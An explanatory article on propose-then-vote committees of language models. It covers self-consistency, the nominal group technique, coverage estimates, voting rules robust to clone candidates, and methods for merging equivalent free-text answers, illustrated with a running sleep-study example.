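# Combining open-ended answers from several AI models by proposing candidates and voting on them

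## Why free-form answers need a shared list before they can be voted on

Propose-then-vote is a procedure for getting one answer from several large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, when a question calls for free text. The group of models is called a committee. Each model first writes its own answer. A person or a program then merges the answers into one shared list, in which each distinct answer appears once, and the models vote on the entries. The hope is that when one model makes a mistake, the others will not make the same one.

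A shared list of candidate answers is an unusual step in voting. If five models do the same sum, you can count how many answered 408 and how many answered 418 without making a list first. Most of the early work on voting with language models dealt with questions of this sort.

### Counting answers that match

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, put the same question to a single model many times over. They had the model write out its reasoning before each answer, and let it pick its words partly at random so that the attempts took different routes. Then they threw the reasoning away, kept the final answers and took the most frequent one. They named the method self-consistency. If $m$ attempts end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the result is

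$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where the term $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ equals 1 if attempt $i$ ended in the answer $a$, and 0 otherwise. So the sum is just the number of votes for $a$. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B model got 56.5% right with a single chain of reasoning and 74.4% with forty attempts and a count. (Current models no longer find such problems hard, but the size of the gain is still striking for so crude a method.) Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the attempts that the model itself rated as more probable. With the weights adjusted for length the score was 74.1%, so nothing was lost by giving every attempt one equal vote.

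Counting votes relies on the idea that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. According to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the count can therefore recover the right answer even when the model is right only 30% of the time. For example, if ten different wrong answers share the other 70% evenly, forty attempts give the right answer about twelve votes and each wrong one about three.

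The right answer wins in that case only because the wrong answers are scattered. If 40% of attempts give the same wrong answer, it beats the right one by about sixteen votes to twelve, and further attempts only make its win more certain. The textbook also describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of attempts, which is true only for questions where the right answer is the most likely single answer.

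Voting depends on the expression $a_i = a$, so a program must be able to tell whether two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues used a parser that took the first number after the words "The answer is" in maths problems, and the whole phrase after those words in commonsense questions. They acknowledged that the method applies only where the answer comes from a fixed set, although it could in principle extend to open text, given a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, also treat exact matching as limited to arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and replace it with a numerical score of similarity in meaning.

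### Five answers to one question

Suppose a researcher plans to test a sleep app by having twenty volunteers use it for a month and then report whether they sleep better. The researcher asks five AI models, A to E, to name the plan's main weakness. Model A writes that twenty people are too few to show an effect. Model B calls the study underpowered. Model E writes that one or two unusual sleepers could swing the result. Model C writes that there is no control group, meaning no comparable people who go without the app. Model D writes that the outcome is self-reported.

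The self-consistency formula gives each of these five replies one vote. It counts A, B and E as separate answers, even though all three complain that the sample is too small.

When answers are one sentence long, they differ mostly in wording, and a better parser could match nearly all of them. Longer answers can overlap in part, which makes it unclear whether they count as the same. Two lists of five risks might have three in common, so that they neither agree nor contradict each other. It probably makes sense to vote on each risk separately, which means someone has to break up the lists before voting starts. Two research plans might share a question and a method but differ in how they recruit people. Whether they count as one plan depends on whether the person asking cares about recruitment. One explanation can also contain another. For example, "a bolt failed" is compatible with "road salt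 corroded a bolt until it failed", and a supporter of the second presumably accepts the first as well.

Similarity also doesn't sort answers into definite groups the way equality does. If $a = b$ and $b = c$, then $a = c$, but one answer can be similar to a second, and the second to a third, while the first and third have little in common. The groups therefore depend on where someone draws the boundaries, which has to happen before the vote so that voters know what they are voting for.

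### The four steps

Propose-then-vote gives the cutting a step of its own.

1. **Propose.** Each proposer $i$ answers the question without seeing the other answers. Its proposal is $p_i$.
2. **Merge.** Proposals that make the same point become one candidate $c$. The candidates together form the catalogue, $K$. The models whose proposals went into a candidate are its authors, $\mathrm{auth}(c)$.
3. **Vote.** Each voter $i$ sees the whole catalogue and picks one candidate from it. This choice is its ballot, $b_i$.
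4. **Tally.** The votes for each candidate are $T(c) = \sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[b_i = c]$, where $i$ runs over the voters, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

The last line is the self-consistency formula with ballots in place of answers. Every $b_i$ is now an entry on a known list, so exact matching works. The catalogue supplies the fixed answer set that Wang and colleagues had to assume, which turns an open question into a multiple-choice question whose options the proposers wrote.

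The notation allows the proposers and the voters to be different models. If one group writes all the candidates and casts all the votes, it is a closed committee. Some of its ballots may be self-votes, meaning that the voter is an author of the candidate it votes for ($i \in \mathrm{auth}(b_i)$). The rest are outside votes.

The five models reviewing the sleep study are a closed committee. Merging leaves three candidates: X (the sample is too small), Y (there is no control group) and Z (the outcome is self-reported). The full record looks like this:

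| Model | Proposal | Candidate | Ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Twenty people are too few to show an effect | X | X |
| B | The study is underpowered | X | X |
| C | There is no control group | Y | Y |
| D | The outcome is self-reported | Z | Y |
| E | One or two unusual sleepers could swing the result | X | X |

So $\mathrm{auth}(X) = \{A, B, E\}$, and the tally is $T(X) = 3$, $T(Y) = 2$, $T(Z) = 0$.

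Voting adds information that counting each candidate's proposers after merging would miss. That count gives three for X and one each for Y and Z, but model D, which proposed Z, chose Y after seeing the full list. A model's vote can differ from its proposal because it votes on every member's candidates, including points it had missed when working alone.

### The nominal group technique

The management researchers André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven worked out much the same sequence for people in the late 1960s. Their nominal group technique is for meetings in which a group has to produce ideas and then choose among them. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes the classic form. The participants, ideally no more than seven, spend up to twenty minutes silently writing down ideas. A facilitator goes round the table, taking one idea at a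 time from each person and recording it word for word, without discussion, until nobody has anything new. The group then discusses the list to make sure everyone understands each entry, and may combine similar ideas if all the participants agree. Finally, each person privately ranks a handful of favourites, commonly five, with five points for the most important, and the facilitator adds up the points.

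The silence and turn-taking exist because of how people behave in meetings. Miranda (2026), in *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews*, credits the format with keeping confident, outspoken or senior members from dominating. Language models have no seniority, but the order of the steps still matters because a model that has read another's answer no longer answers independently.

The human version differs most in how ideas are merged. The people who wrote the ideas are in the room and can object when the facilitator wants to merge theirs with someone else's. An AI committee can leave the merging to a program or a single model, with no chance for the models that wrote the answers to object. McMillan and colleagues add that a facilitator can skip the grouping if participants find it too difficult, but that this leaves a longer list that is harder to vote on. In the sleep-study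 example, skipping it would put three wordings of X on the ballot as competing options.

The technique's long use does not show that it finds correct answers. In *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, Boje and Murnighan (1978) had undergraduates estimate quantities such as the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills in a pound. The nominal groups ended up further from the truth than simple averages of estimates from people who had worked alone. Yet their members rated their method the highest and grew more confident from round to round. The experiment is an imperfect test of the full technique, because Boje and Murnighan averaged the estimates instead of holding a vote, and numbers can be combined without a shared list. It mostly tests the discussion, a part of the technique that the four steps above leave out.

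In *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models*, Do, Duong and colleagues (2024) adapted Delbecq and Van de Ven's technique to AI by having one model play several experts. They replaced the technique's vote with a step that combines the experts' answers into a new one. They note that combining long answers is difficult "even for humans".

### Karpathy's LLM Council

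In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy released LLM Council, a small program he built largely with AI assistants. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces his description, in which the models "review and rank each other's work" before a "Chairman LLM" produces the final response. VentureBeat reported that the original models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, with Gemini 3 also serving as chairman.

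Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) adapted the code for eye-clinic cases in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*. The paper describes three stages. First, the four models answer independently. Second, the program replaces the models' names with letters and sends all four answers to every model. Each model comments on the strengths and weaknesses of every answer, including its own, and ranks them from best to worst. Third, the chairman reads the question, the answers and the reviews, and writes a final answer.

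The first two stages of Karpathy's program are close to proposing and voting, but the program doesn't merge answers, so two answers that make the same point compete with each other for rank. The main difference from a vote is that, although the program calculates an average rank for each answer, the chairman can overrule the favourite or write something that no member proposed. In the four-step procedure, the result is always an entry from the catalogue, and anyone can check the count. For the sleep study, a chairman could well return a paragraph that covers the small sample, the missing control group and the self-reporting. The researcher might find that more useful than X alone, but would not learn from it which weakness the committee considers the main one.

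Karpathy said the models were "surprisingly willing to select another LLM's response as superior to their own", according to VentureBeat. When he used the program to read book chapters, the models kept praising GPT-5.1 and ranking Claude last, while he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. This is an anecdote about one reader and four models, but it raises the possibility that models agree with each other because they favor the same style.

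Misaghi and colleagues have firmer numbers, from 100 written cases with known diagnoses. Their council of flagship models got 95.0% of the diagnoses right, compared with an average of 90.8% for its members working alone. Councils of cheaper models and of open-source models gained more. However, the average member is easier to beat than the best one. A chairman also wrote every council answer, so the gain comes from ranking and rewriting combined, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much is due to the ranking.

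## Collecting the proposals

An answer that no model proposes cannot win the vote. Suppose the sleep study's main weakness is that one month is too short to show whether any benefit lasts. None of the five models mentioned this, so even if they judged every proposal perfectly, they would still choose the wrong weakness.

Collecting proposals requires deciding which models to ask, how many answers to take from each, and whether the models may read each other's answers before writing their own. These choices all affect coverage, which is the chance that at least one of the proposed answers is good.

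### Calculating coverage

Let $p_i$ be the chance that proposer $i$ gives a good answer, so that it fails with probability $1 - p_i$. If the $n$ proposers fail independently of each other, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. Coverage is whatever remains:

$$C = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If five models each find a good answer 30% of the time and fail independently, all five fail with probability $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. Coverage, the chance that at least one of them finds a good answer, is then about 83%, even though each model is weak on its own.

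But if all five models succeed on exactly the same questions, the last four add nothing to the first, and coverage falls to 30%. If their successes are spread widely enough across different questions, coverage can exceed 83% and even reach 100%. With the same success rates, coverage can therefore be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, treats the cases in between by assuming that every model fails on a share $\pi$ of questions and that each model fails independently with probability $\alpha$ on the rest. Coverage with $n$ models is then $(1-\pi)(1-\alpha^n)$. If $\pi$ is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, each model succeeds on 30% of questions, five models together cover only 58%, and adding more cannot raise coverage above 60%.

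Chen shows that coverage can't, in general, be estimated from how often pairs of models fail together. Three models could each be wrong half the time, with every pair wrong together a quarter of the time, in more than one way. If all three are right on a quarter of questions and exactly two are wrong on the rest, coverage is 100%. If exactly one is wrong on three quarters of questions and all three are wrong on the remaining quarter, coverage is 75%. The only safe method is to count the questions on which every model fails.

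Chen made that count for several sets of questions. On one set of maths problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2%, while an estimate from their pairwise correlations gave 2.1%. A second test used graduate-level science questions from a benchmark called GPQA-Diamond. In multiple-choice form, none of 79 questions defeated every model. With the options removed, 18 models all failed on 10 of the 79, or 12.7%. (A panel of five AI judges marked the free-text answers by majority. Requiring all the judges to accept an answer raised the figure to 24.1%, and requiring only one lowered it to 3.8%.)

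Part of the difference is luck. If eighteen models guessed independently among four options, they would all be wrong on fewer than one question in a hundred. Free-text questions have no options to guess from, so multiple-choice tests probably overstate the coverage of a committee that has to write its own options.

High coverage also doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models chose the right option on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Majority voting counts only first answers, and models might choose differently after seeing the full list. Its poor result therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that no rule for combining the answers could recover the difference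 without an answer key.

### Which models to ask

Models from different companies are less independent than they appear. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked each of 105 models for one-word replies to prompts such as "Name a tree", giving each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that didn't give the most common answer tended to agree on the second most common. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. In 18 of 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

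"Oak" is not a wrong answer, so this test measures variety and provides little information about mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied mistakes directly and found that models share more wrong answers when they come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. More accurate models also share more of their errors. Choosing the strongest models for a committee therefore raises individual success rates but makes the models somewhat less independent.

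Using models from different developers helps, though perhaps not by much. On a mixture of standard benchmarks, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families.

If some practice questions with known answers are available, one can choose the models more directly, each time adding the one that solves the most questions that none of the models chosen so far can solve. Suppose model P solves six of ten practice questions, Q solves five of those same six, and R solves only two, both of which P misses. Adding R to P raises the number of questions solved by at least one model from six to eight, while adding Q leaves it at six, even though R is the weakest of the three.

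In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a harder version of the problem, in which another model, the summarizer, reads the proposals and writes the final answer. They combined eight models with five prompts to make forty possible proposers, and used 400 questions with known answers to choose five. Their "model-first greedy" method adds one proposer at a time. In each round it finds the model that most improves the summarizer's accuracy, averaged over that model's prompts, then picks the best of those prompts. Another method, "truth-prediction greedy", needs less computation. It trains a small program to predict the correct option from the proposers' options, and keeps the proposers that most improve its predictions.

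| Rule for choosing proposers | AIME (maths) | MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Five prompts of the most accurate model | 34.9% | 72.2% |
| The five most accurate proposers | 37.7% | 74.6% |
| The most accurate, then those that disagree most | 48.3% | 68.3% |
| Truth-prediction greedy | 61.1% | 75.5% |
| Model-first greedy | 65.4% | 73.8% |
| All forty | 65.8% | 72.4% |

Choosing by accuracy did badly on the maths problems, and choosing by disagreement did badly on the mixed subjects. The two greedy methods avoided both failures, but model-first greedy needed 16,000 summarizer calls to make its choice, while truth-prediction greedy needed none. The exact figures won't carry over to a propose-then-vote committee, because all the questions were multiple-choice and a vote has no summarizer.

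Zhang and colleagues also found that adding a weak proposer can make the summarizer less accurate, although it can never reduce coverage. Weak models can also make a vote less accurate. Across 455 groups of three models, Chen found that a majority vote did worse on average than the group's best member, by about ten percentage points on the harder questions, because weaker models outvoted the strong one. This suggests letting a weak but unusual model propose answers but not vote.

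Many open-ended tasks have no marked practice questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a method for these tasks that needs only samples of the models' writing. Tieman and Markou compress two models' replies to the same prompt, both separately and together. If the compressed joint file is hardly bigger than the file for one reply, the replies share a lot of structure. Tieman and Markou correct for length and the mix of characters by repeating the measurement on scrambled text.

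One study used replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts to pick the five-model groups with the most varied writing, as measured by compression, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for groups of equal ability. Coverage, the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly, rose by only 0.39 percentage points. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the compression measure was held fixed.

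### One answer or many

Another way to get more proposals is to ask the same models again. How much this helps depends on how a model's successes are spread across questions. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, five attempts have an 83% chance of including a correct answer, the same as five independent models with that success rate. If it always succeeds on 30% of questions and never on the others, further attempts add nothing.

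In practice, models' errors are partly correlated. In one experiment, Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from the best model, but only 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Combining three different models beat combining three samples from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average.

Asking a model for a list has an advantage over asking it repeatedly for one answer, because the model can see its earlier suggestions and avoid repeating them. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that separate AI sessions tend to produce less varied ideas than separate people. It also discusses a prompt that uses this advantage of lists by having the model first draft short summaries of its ideas, then revise them to be bolder and more distinct from each other.

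Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tested such prompts on ideas for new products for college students. Step-by-step prompting, assigning the model different personas, and pooling ideas from several companies' models each made the ideas more varied. The range kept widening without levelling off as the number of ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, though the AI still had trouble producing some kinds of idea that people had found.

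CHOIR, a method from Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, uses repeated lists to separate the answer a model gives by default from the rest of what it can produce. The idea comes from anthropology, where researchers ask people to list, say, all the illnesses they can think of, and treat the items that come up early and often as the most prominent. CHOIR asks each model for its top 25 answers to a question, ranked by confidence. It repeats the request with two wordings and up to three temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), five times for each combination. After grouping entries that mean the same thing, it gives each concept $c$ a score called Smith's S, which is the average of the marks $m_k(c)$ that the concept earns on the separate lists:

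$$S(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} m_k(c), \qquad m_k(c) = 1 - \frac{r_k(c) - 1}{\ell_k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of lists, $\ell_k$ is the length of list $k$, and $r_k(c)$ is the rank of concept $c$ in that list. A concept's mark is 1 on a list where it ranks first and 0 on a list that omits it.

For example, suppose model D lists five weaknesses of the sleep study on four separate occasions. Self-reporting comes first every time and scores 1, so it is the model's default. The shortness of the study comes fourth on two of the lists and scores $(0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.2$. A single answer from model D would almost certainly have missed it. A point that came second on one list and appeared on no others would also score 0.2, so finding the lower-ranked points that the model raises consistently also requires counting how many lists each one appears on.

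Wigler and Tsfasman ran CHOIR with nine models on 100 real open-ended prompts, ranging from jokes to advice. The models' lists overlapped more than chance would predict on 93 of the prompts. The overlap averaged 6.5 times the chance level on the 24 prompts that CHOIR classed as narrowest, but was barely above chance on the 13 widest. This difference is partly due to how CHOIR scores width, since overlap lowers a prompt's width score.

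The second wording told models to push beyond their first instincts. On 65 of the 100 prompts, more than half the concepts it produced had not appeared under the first wording. Some of these might have appeared anyway in more lists from the first wording, but the result still suggests that a model's first list leaves out much of what it could propose.

The lists also differed consistently from model to model. In a further run, in which the models also played assigned personas, a simple classifier correctly identified which of the nine models had produced a set of concepts 87.7% of the time. Accuracy was only 32.3% for telling apart five personas of the same model, compared with 20% for guessing. This is a reason for a committee to add a second model before a second persona. None of these tests measured the quality of the rarer concepts, so longer lists add variety, but it is unclear how much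 they add to coverage.

### Working alone or after discussion

In the four-step procedure, proposers write without seeing each other's answers. Letting them talk first might help them build on each other's ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested different ways of doing this by generating more than 10,000 research proposals. In each session, several copies of a model discussed a topic in assigned roles and then produced one proposal. The researchers ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics for every setting, mostly with DeepSeek-V3.

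They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Ten identical proposals score 1, and ten completely unrelated ones 10. Groups of junior researchers working as equals scored 8.08, and groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. Further tests suggested that the combination of expertise and hierarchy caused the difference, because senior roles produced more variety than junior ones when everyone spoke as equals.

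Larger groups gained little. As groups grew from three members to seven, the score per member fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying these scores by group size gives totals of about 3.1 ideas for three members and 3.3 for seven.

These comparisons all involve discussion, so they don't show what happens without it. The closest test is a version of the nominal group technique, in which the copies wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's. This format produced the most varied initial ideas of the three tested, with much more variety than ordinary discussion. But writing separately can only preserve variety that a model already has. GPT-5.1's proposals stayed similar under every arrangement Chen and colleagues tried.

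The more varied groups scored slightly lower on quality, with 7.88 out of 10 for the junior groups against 8.50 for the experts. DeepSeek-V3 did the grading, so it was mostly grading its own work. For propose-then-vote, more variety is probably better even at slightly lower quality, because voters can reject a weak candidate but can't choose one that nobody proposed. If discussion is useful, it can come after the models have submitted their proposals.

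### HybridQuestion

*HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these designs, which was used to choose the top scientific breakthroughs of 2025 and the top scientific questions for 2026 across five fields: AI, physics, chemistry, biology and economics.

Six models wrote the proposals. Half were American, namely Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half were Chinese, namely Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. Each model wrote 100 proposals for each of the two lists, which made two pools of 600. The models worked separately but from the same briefing, which GPT-5 had compiled from prominent research papers and web research. Choosing models from two countries may have reduced their shared bias, but a topic missing from the briefing was probably missing from most of the proposals too.

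The same six models then voted to cut each pool to 100 entries. Each model could approve 100 entries, as many as it had proposed, so the limit did not prevent a model from voting only for its own proposals. The paper does not describe merging duplicates before this vote.

People joined at the next stage, when 30 graduate students and 70 AI voters each approved as many of the 100 entries as they liked. All votes had equal weight, and the top 30 entries advanced. Ten professors and 30 AI voters then cast ten votes each to reduce the 30 to ten, and the two highest scorers received the final honours. Each professor's vote counted seven times as much as an AI vote, so the professors controlled 700 of the 1,000 points although they made up a quarter of the panel.

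Zhao and colleagues compared the human and AI votes in the field of AI. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two groups distribute their votes identically and grows as the distributions diverge. For breakthroughs, it fell from 0.394 in the student round to 0.209 in the professor round. Both groups gave the most votes to the same entry, on models that learn to reflect on their own reasoning through pure reinforcement learning (training by reward). For future questions, the distance changed little, from 0.370 to 0.352. A question about how to build common standards for evaluating AI got seven votes from the ten professors and none from the 30 AI voters.

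The researchers suggest that AI voters came closer to human judgement when they played professors instead of students. That may be right, but the second round also had different people, a different voting rule and a shorter list from which both groups had already removed the entries they liked least. The researchers also read the split over evaluation standards as a sign that people care more about practical foundations, while AI favours theoretical capabilities. But all the AI voters in both rounds were GPT-5 playing different characters, so thirty of them ignoring a question could easily reflect one model's preference.

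## Turning the proposals into a catalogue

When six models each write a hundred proposals from the same briefing, as in HybridQuestion, they are bound to repeat each other. Repeats left on the list can change the result.

In the sleep study, models A, B and E all name the small sample as a flaw, but in different words. If nobody merges their answers, A, B and E each vote for their own wording, so each wording gets one vote and the missing control group wins with two, from C and D. If someone merges the three wordings before the vote, the small sample wins by three votes to two, even though the models' judgments haven't changed. The small sample could also win without merging if A, B and E all picked the same wording, but they vote separately and can't coordinate.

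### Vote splitting and clones

Similar candidates often split their supporters in ordinary elections too. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) gives the example of the vote to name the Canadian city of Thunder Bay, in which "Lakehead" and "The Lakehead" were separate options and both lost. According to the paper, it is hard to find several politicians who are both popular and alike, but usually very easy to write many nearly identical proposals. Language models produce such proposals even when they aren't asked to.

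In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test of whether a voting rule has this weakness, known as independence of clones. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) sets out two conditions that must hold when one clone leaves the ballot:

1. A candidate outside the group of clones wins afterwards if and only if it won before.
2. One of the remaining clones wins afterwards if and only if one of the clones won before.

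The sleep study shows that plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite, fails the test. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and moves its ballots to their next choice, passes. If all five models rank the three wordings of X next to each other, each eliminated wording's ballot moves to another wording, until a single wording leads Y by three to two. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) notes that Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method, which both compare candidates two at a time, also pass.

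Duplicates can also help a candidate. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Suppose A, B and E rank the merged candidates X, Y, Z, while C and D rank them Y, Z, X. Y wins by seven points to six. If the ballot instead lists all three wordings of X separately, A, B and E rank every wording above Y, and Y's total is 11. Suppose each wording gets nine points from A, B and E combined, and C and D both prefer A's wording to the other two. A's wording then wins with 13 points.

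A clone-proof rule would make merging unnecessary if every voter always ranked duplicates together. A single exception can remove this guarantee, as an example adapted from Delemazure shows. Of five voters, two rank the candidates $a, b, c$, two rank them $c, b, a$, and one ranks them $a, c, b$. Then $b$ and $c$ are exact clones, and $a$ and $b$ are neighbours on every ballot but one. If $a$ wins, removing it should make its near-clone $b$ the winner, but $c$ beats $b$ by three to two. If $b$ or $c$ wins, removing $b$ should leave $c$ the winner, but $a$ beats $c$ by three to two. So every rule that follows the majority when only two candidates remain must treat some near-clones differently from exact ones.

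Delemazure also checked how often this happens in practice. One of the datasets resembles a small committee's vote. In each of its 2,581 cases, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarize their opinions. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of these cases, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. The table gives the share of clone pairs for which removing a clone did not change the result.

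| Voting rule | Exact clones | Pairs that one of the five voters ranked apart |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 100% | 85% |
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% |

The voters were people, and AI models might rank duplicates more or less consistently than people do. Still, a clone-proof rule looks like a useful backup when merging misses duplicates, though a poor replacement for merging.

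### Cutting answers into units

Before looking for duplicates, one has to decide what to compare, and part of this is cleaning the text. For a contest on questions about exam images, Basem and Christlein (2026, *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*) removed leftover reasoning, answer prefixes, stray tags and extra spaces from short answers before combining them across models.

Splitting answers that make several points takes more judgement. If model D had written "there is no control group, and the outcome is self-reported", the editor could split the sentence and record D as having proposed both Y and Z. If the sentence were left whole, it would compete with Y for the same supporters. But the parts of some answers, such as research plans, may only work together, and voting on each part separately could pair a research question with a recruitment method that doesn't suit it.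 A reasonable rule is to split an answer where each part still answers the original question and a voter could accept one part while rejecting the other.

The editor also has to decide whether to compare the reasoning behind answers or only their conclusions. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) compared only the final results for maths problems, as self-consistency does, but compared whole responses for open-ended questions. When a question asks for an explanation, the reasoning is the answer, and ignoring it would merge explanations that have little in common.

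### Detecting equivalents

The simplest test counts shared words, and it fails on the sleep study. Model B's "The study is underpowered" has no words in common with A's "Twenty people are too few to show an effect", but shares half its words with D's "The outcome is self-reported". *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has a similar example, in which "The early Polish state" and "Poland" score zero for overlap. The paper treats the two as identical in meaning, but they might not be in answers to a question about medieval borders, because equivalence depends on the question as well as the answers.

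**Embeddings** handle paraphrases better. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The editor merges two answers if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a chosen threshold. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses embeddings to group answers before a majority vote, on the grounds that embeddings take little compute, give the same result every time and recognise "$5M" and "$5,000,000" as similar.

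The threshold is hard to set, because a value that suits one question is wrong for the next. Ahmed and Elafifi set it separately for each question. Their program starts with every answer in its own group and keeps joining the two closest groups, noting the distance $h$ at each step. It then finds the largest jump between one distance, $h_g$, and the next, $h_{g+1}$, and puts the threshold halfway:

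$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(h_g + h_{g+1})$$

Suppose the five sleep-study answers join at distances of 0.10 (A with B), 0.15 (E with those two), 0.60 (C with D) and 0.70 (all five). The largest jump is from 0.15 to 0.60, so the threshold is 0.375 and the rule correctly produces groups X, Y and Z. But with three or more answers and no ties, the rule always merges at least one pair and leaves at least two groups, even if all the answers are different or all mean the same thing.

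Ahmed and Elafifi used this method on repeated answers from small models. On 120 open-ended prompts, the largest group typically held 97% of the answers. For the prompt "Should I buy a horse?", all 64 answers opened the same way and then listed different factors, and 98% of them fell into one group. Someone asking this question would want those factors as separate candidates. Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their measure counts answers with a shared template as the same even when the substance differs.

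**Entailment** is a stricter test. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other. "Road salt corroded a bolt until it failed" entails "a bolt failed", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two stay separate. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) compared entailment with three kinds of embedding, using four similarity thresholds and a method that sorts answers into a fixed number of groups. Entailment performed better in most configurations.

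A general-purpose language model can judge which answers match. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives the model a question and a numbered list of answers, asks for one group number per answer, and instructs it to ignore hedging such as "I guess". In the prompt's worked example, "I guess Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital city of France" both get 0, while an answer that names Berlin gets 1.

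These judgements are good but still need checking. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found such grouping to be about 94% accurate on short factual questions. The most common mistake was separating long-winded refusals that meant the same thing. *Anchor and Check* (2026) examined 200 pairs that a small entailment model had merged on trivia questions and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. Longer answers have more places to differ, so error rates are probably higher for a committee's proposals.

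In the sleep study, a strict judge could reasonably leave model E's answer out of the merge. Its point about unusual sleepers is a consequence of having few volunteers, but is not quite the claim that there are too few. With only A and B merged, X and Y tie at two votes each.

**Exact tests** are possible for some tasks. The method in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) groups maths answers from different models if their final results are mathematically equal. For code, one can run the programs and compare what they do. SemanticVote, a 2026 method from Jiang, Yi and Zhu that is unrelated to the 2025 paper *Semantic Voting*, works as follows:

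1. A model writes 50 programs for the same task.
2. The model lists ten kinds of input worth trying, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and gives five examples of each.
3. Every program runs on all 50 inputs, and the system records each output or type of error.
4. Programs with identical records form a group.
5. The system returns the shortest program from the largest group that ran without errors. If every group had errors, it uses the largest one.

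Two records either match or don't, so the groups have definite boundaries.

Jiang, Yi and Zhu tested 18 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark. The best method that used these records beat a stricter majority vote by 19 to 52 percentage points, but the stricter vote threw out any program that failed on even one input. Taking the first program with valid syntax scored above 90% every time, close to SemanticVote's range of 90.7% to 98.8%. A more informative baseline compared the structure of the code after standardising variable names. It came within 1.8 to 3.1 points of the best method in the three combinations where it was tested.

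The choice of inputs mattered more than the rule for counting. With one mid-sized model, SemanticVote scored 97.2% using the planned inputs and 86.6% using only the examples in the task description. Poor inputs cause false merges, where different programs are treated as the same. For example, a program that doubles a number and one that squares it give the same outputs for 0 and 2, so it takes an input such as 3 to tell them apart.

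Criticisms of a sleep study can't be run like programs, but asking what the researcher should do about each one might serve a similar purpose. A, B and E all call for more volunteers, C for a comparison group and D for a device that measures sleep. Answers that call for the same action are probably close enough to merge, at least for a researcher who wants to fix the plan.

### Merging too much

Suppose an editor merges two criticisms, the small sample and the missing control group, into one candidate saying that the study can't show whether the app works. The merged candidate gets all five of the committee's votes, but the researcher still doesn't know whether to recruit more people or add a control group.

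When an editor is unsure whether to merge two candidates, it seems safer to leave them separate, because merging too much is harder to correct than merging too little. Voters can see duplicates that stay on the list, and a clone-proof rule limits the damage, but no voting rule can restore a distinction that was removed before voters saw it.

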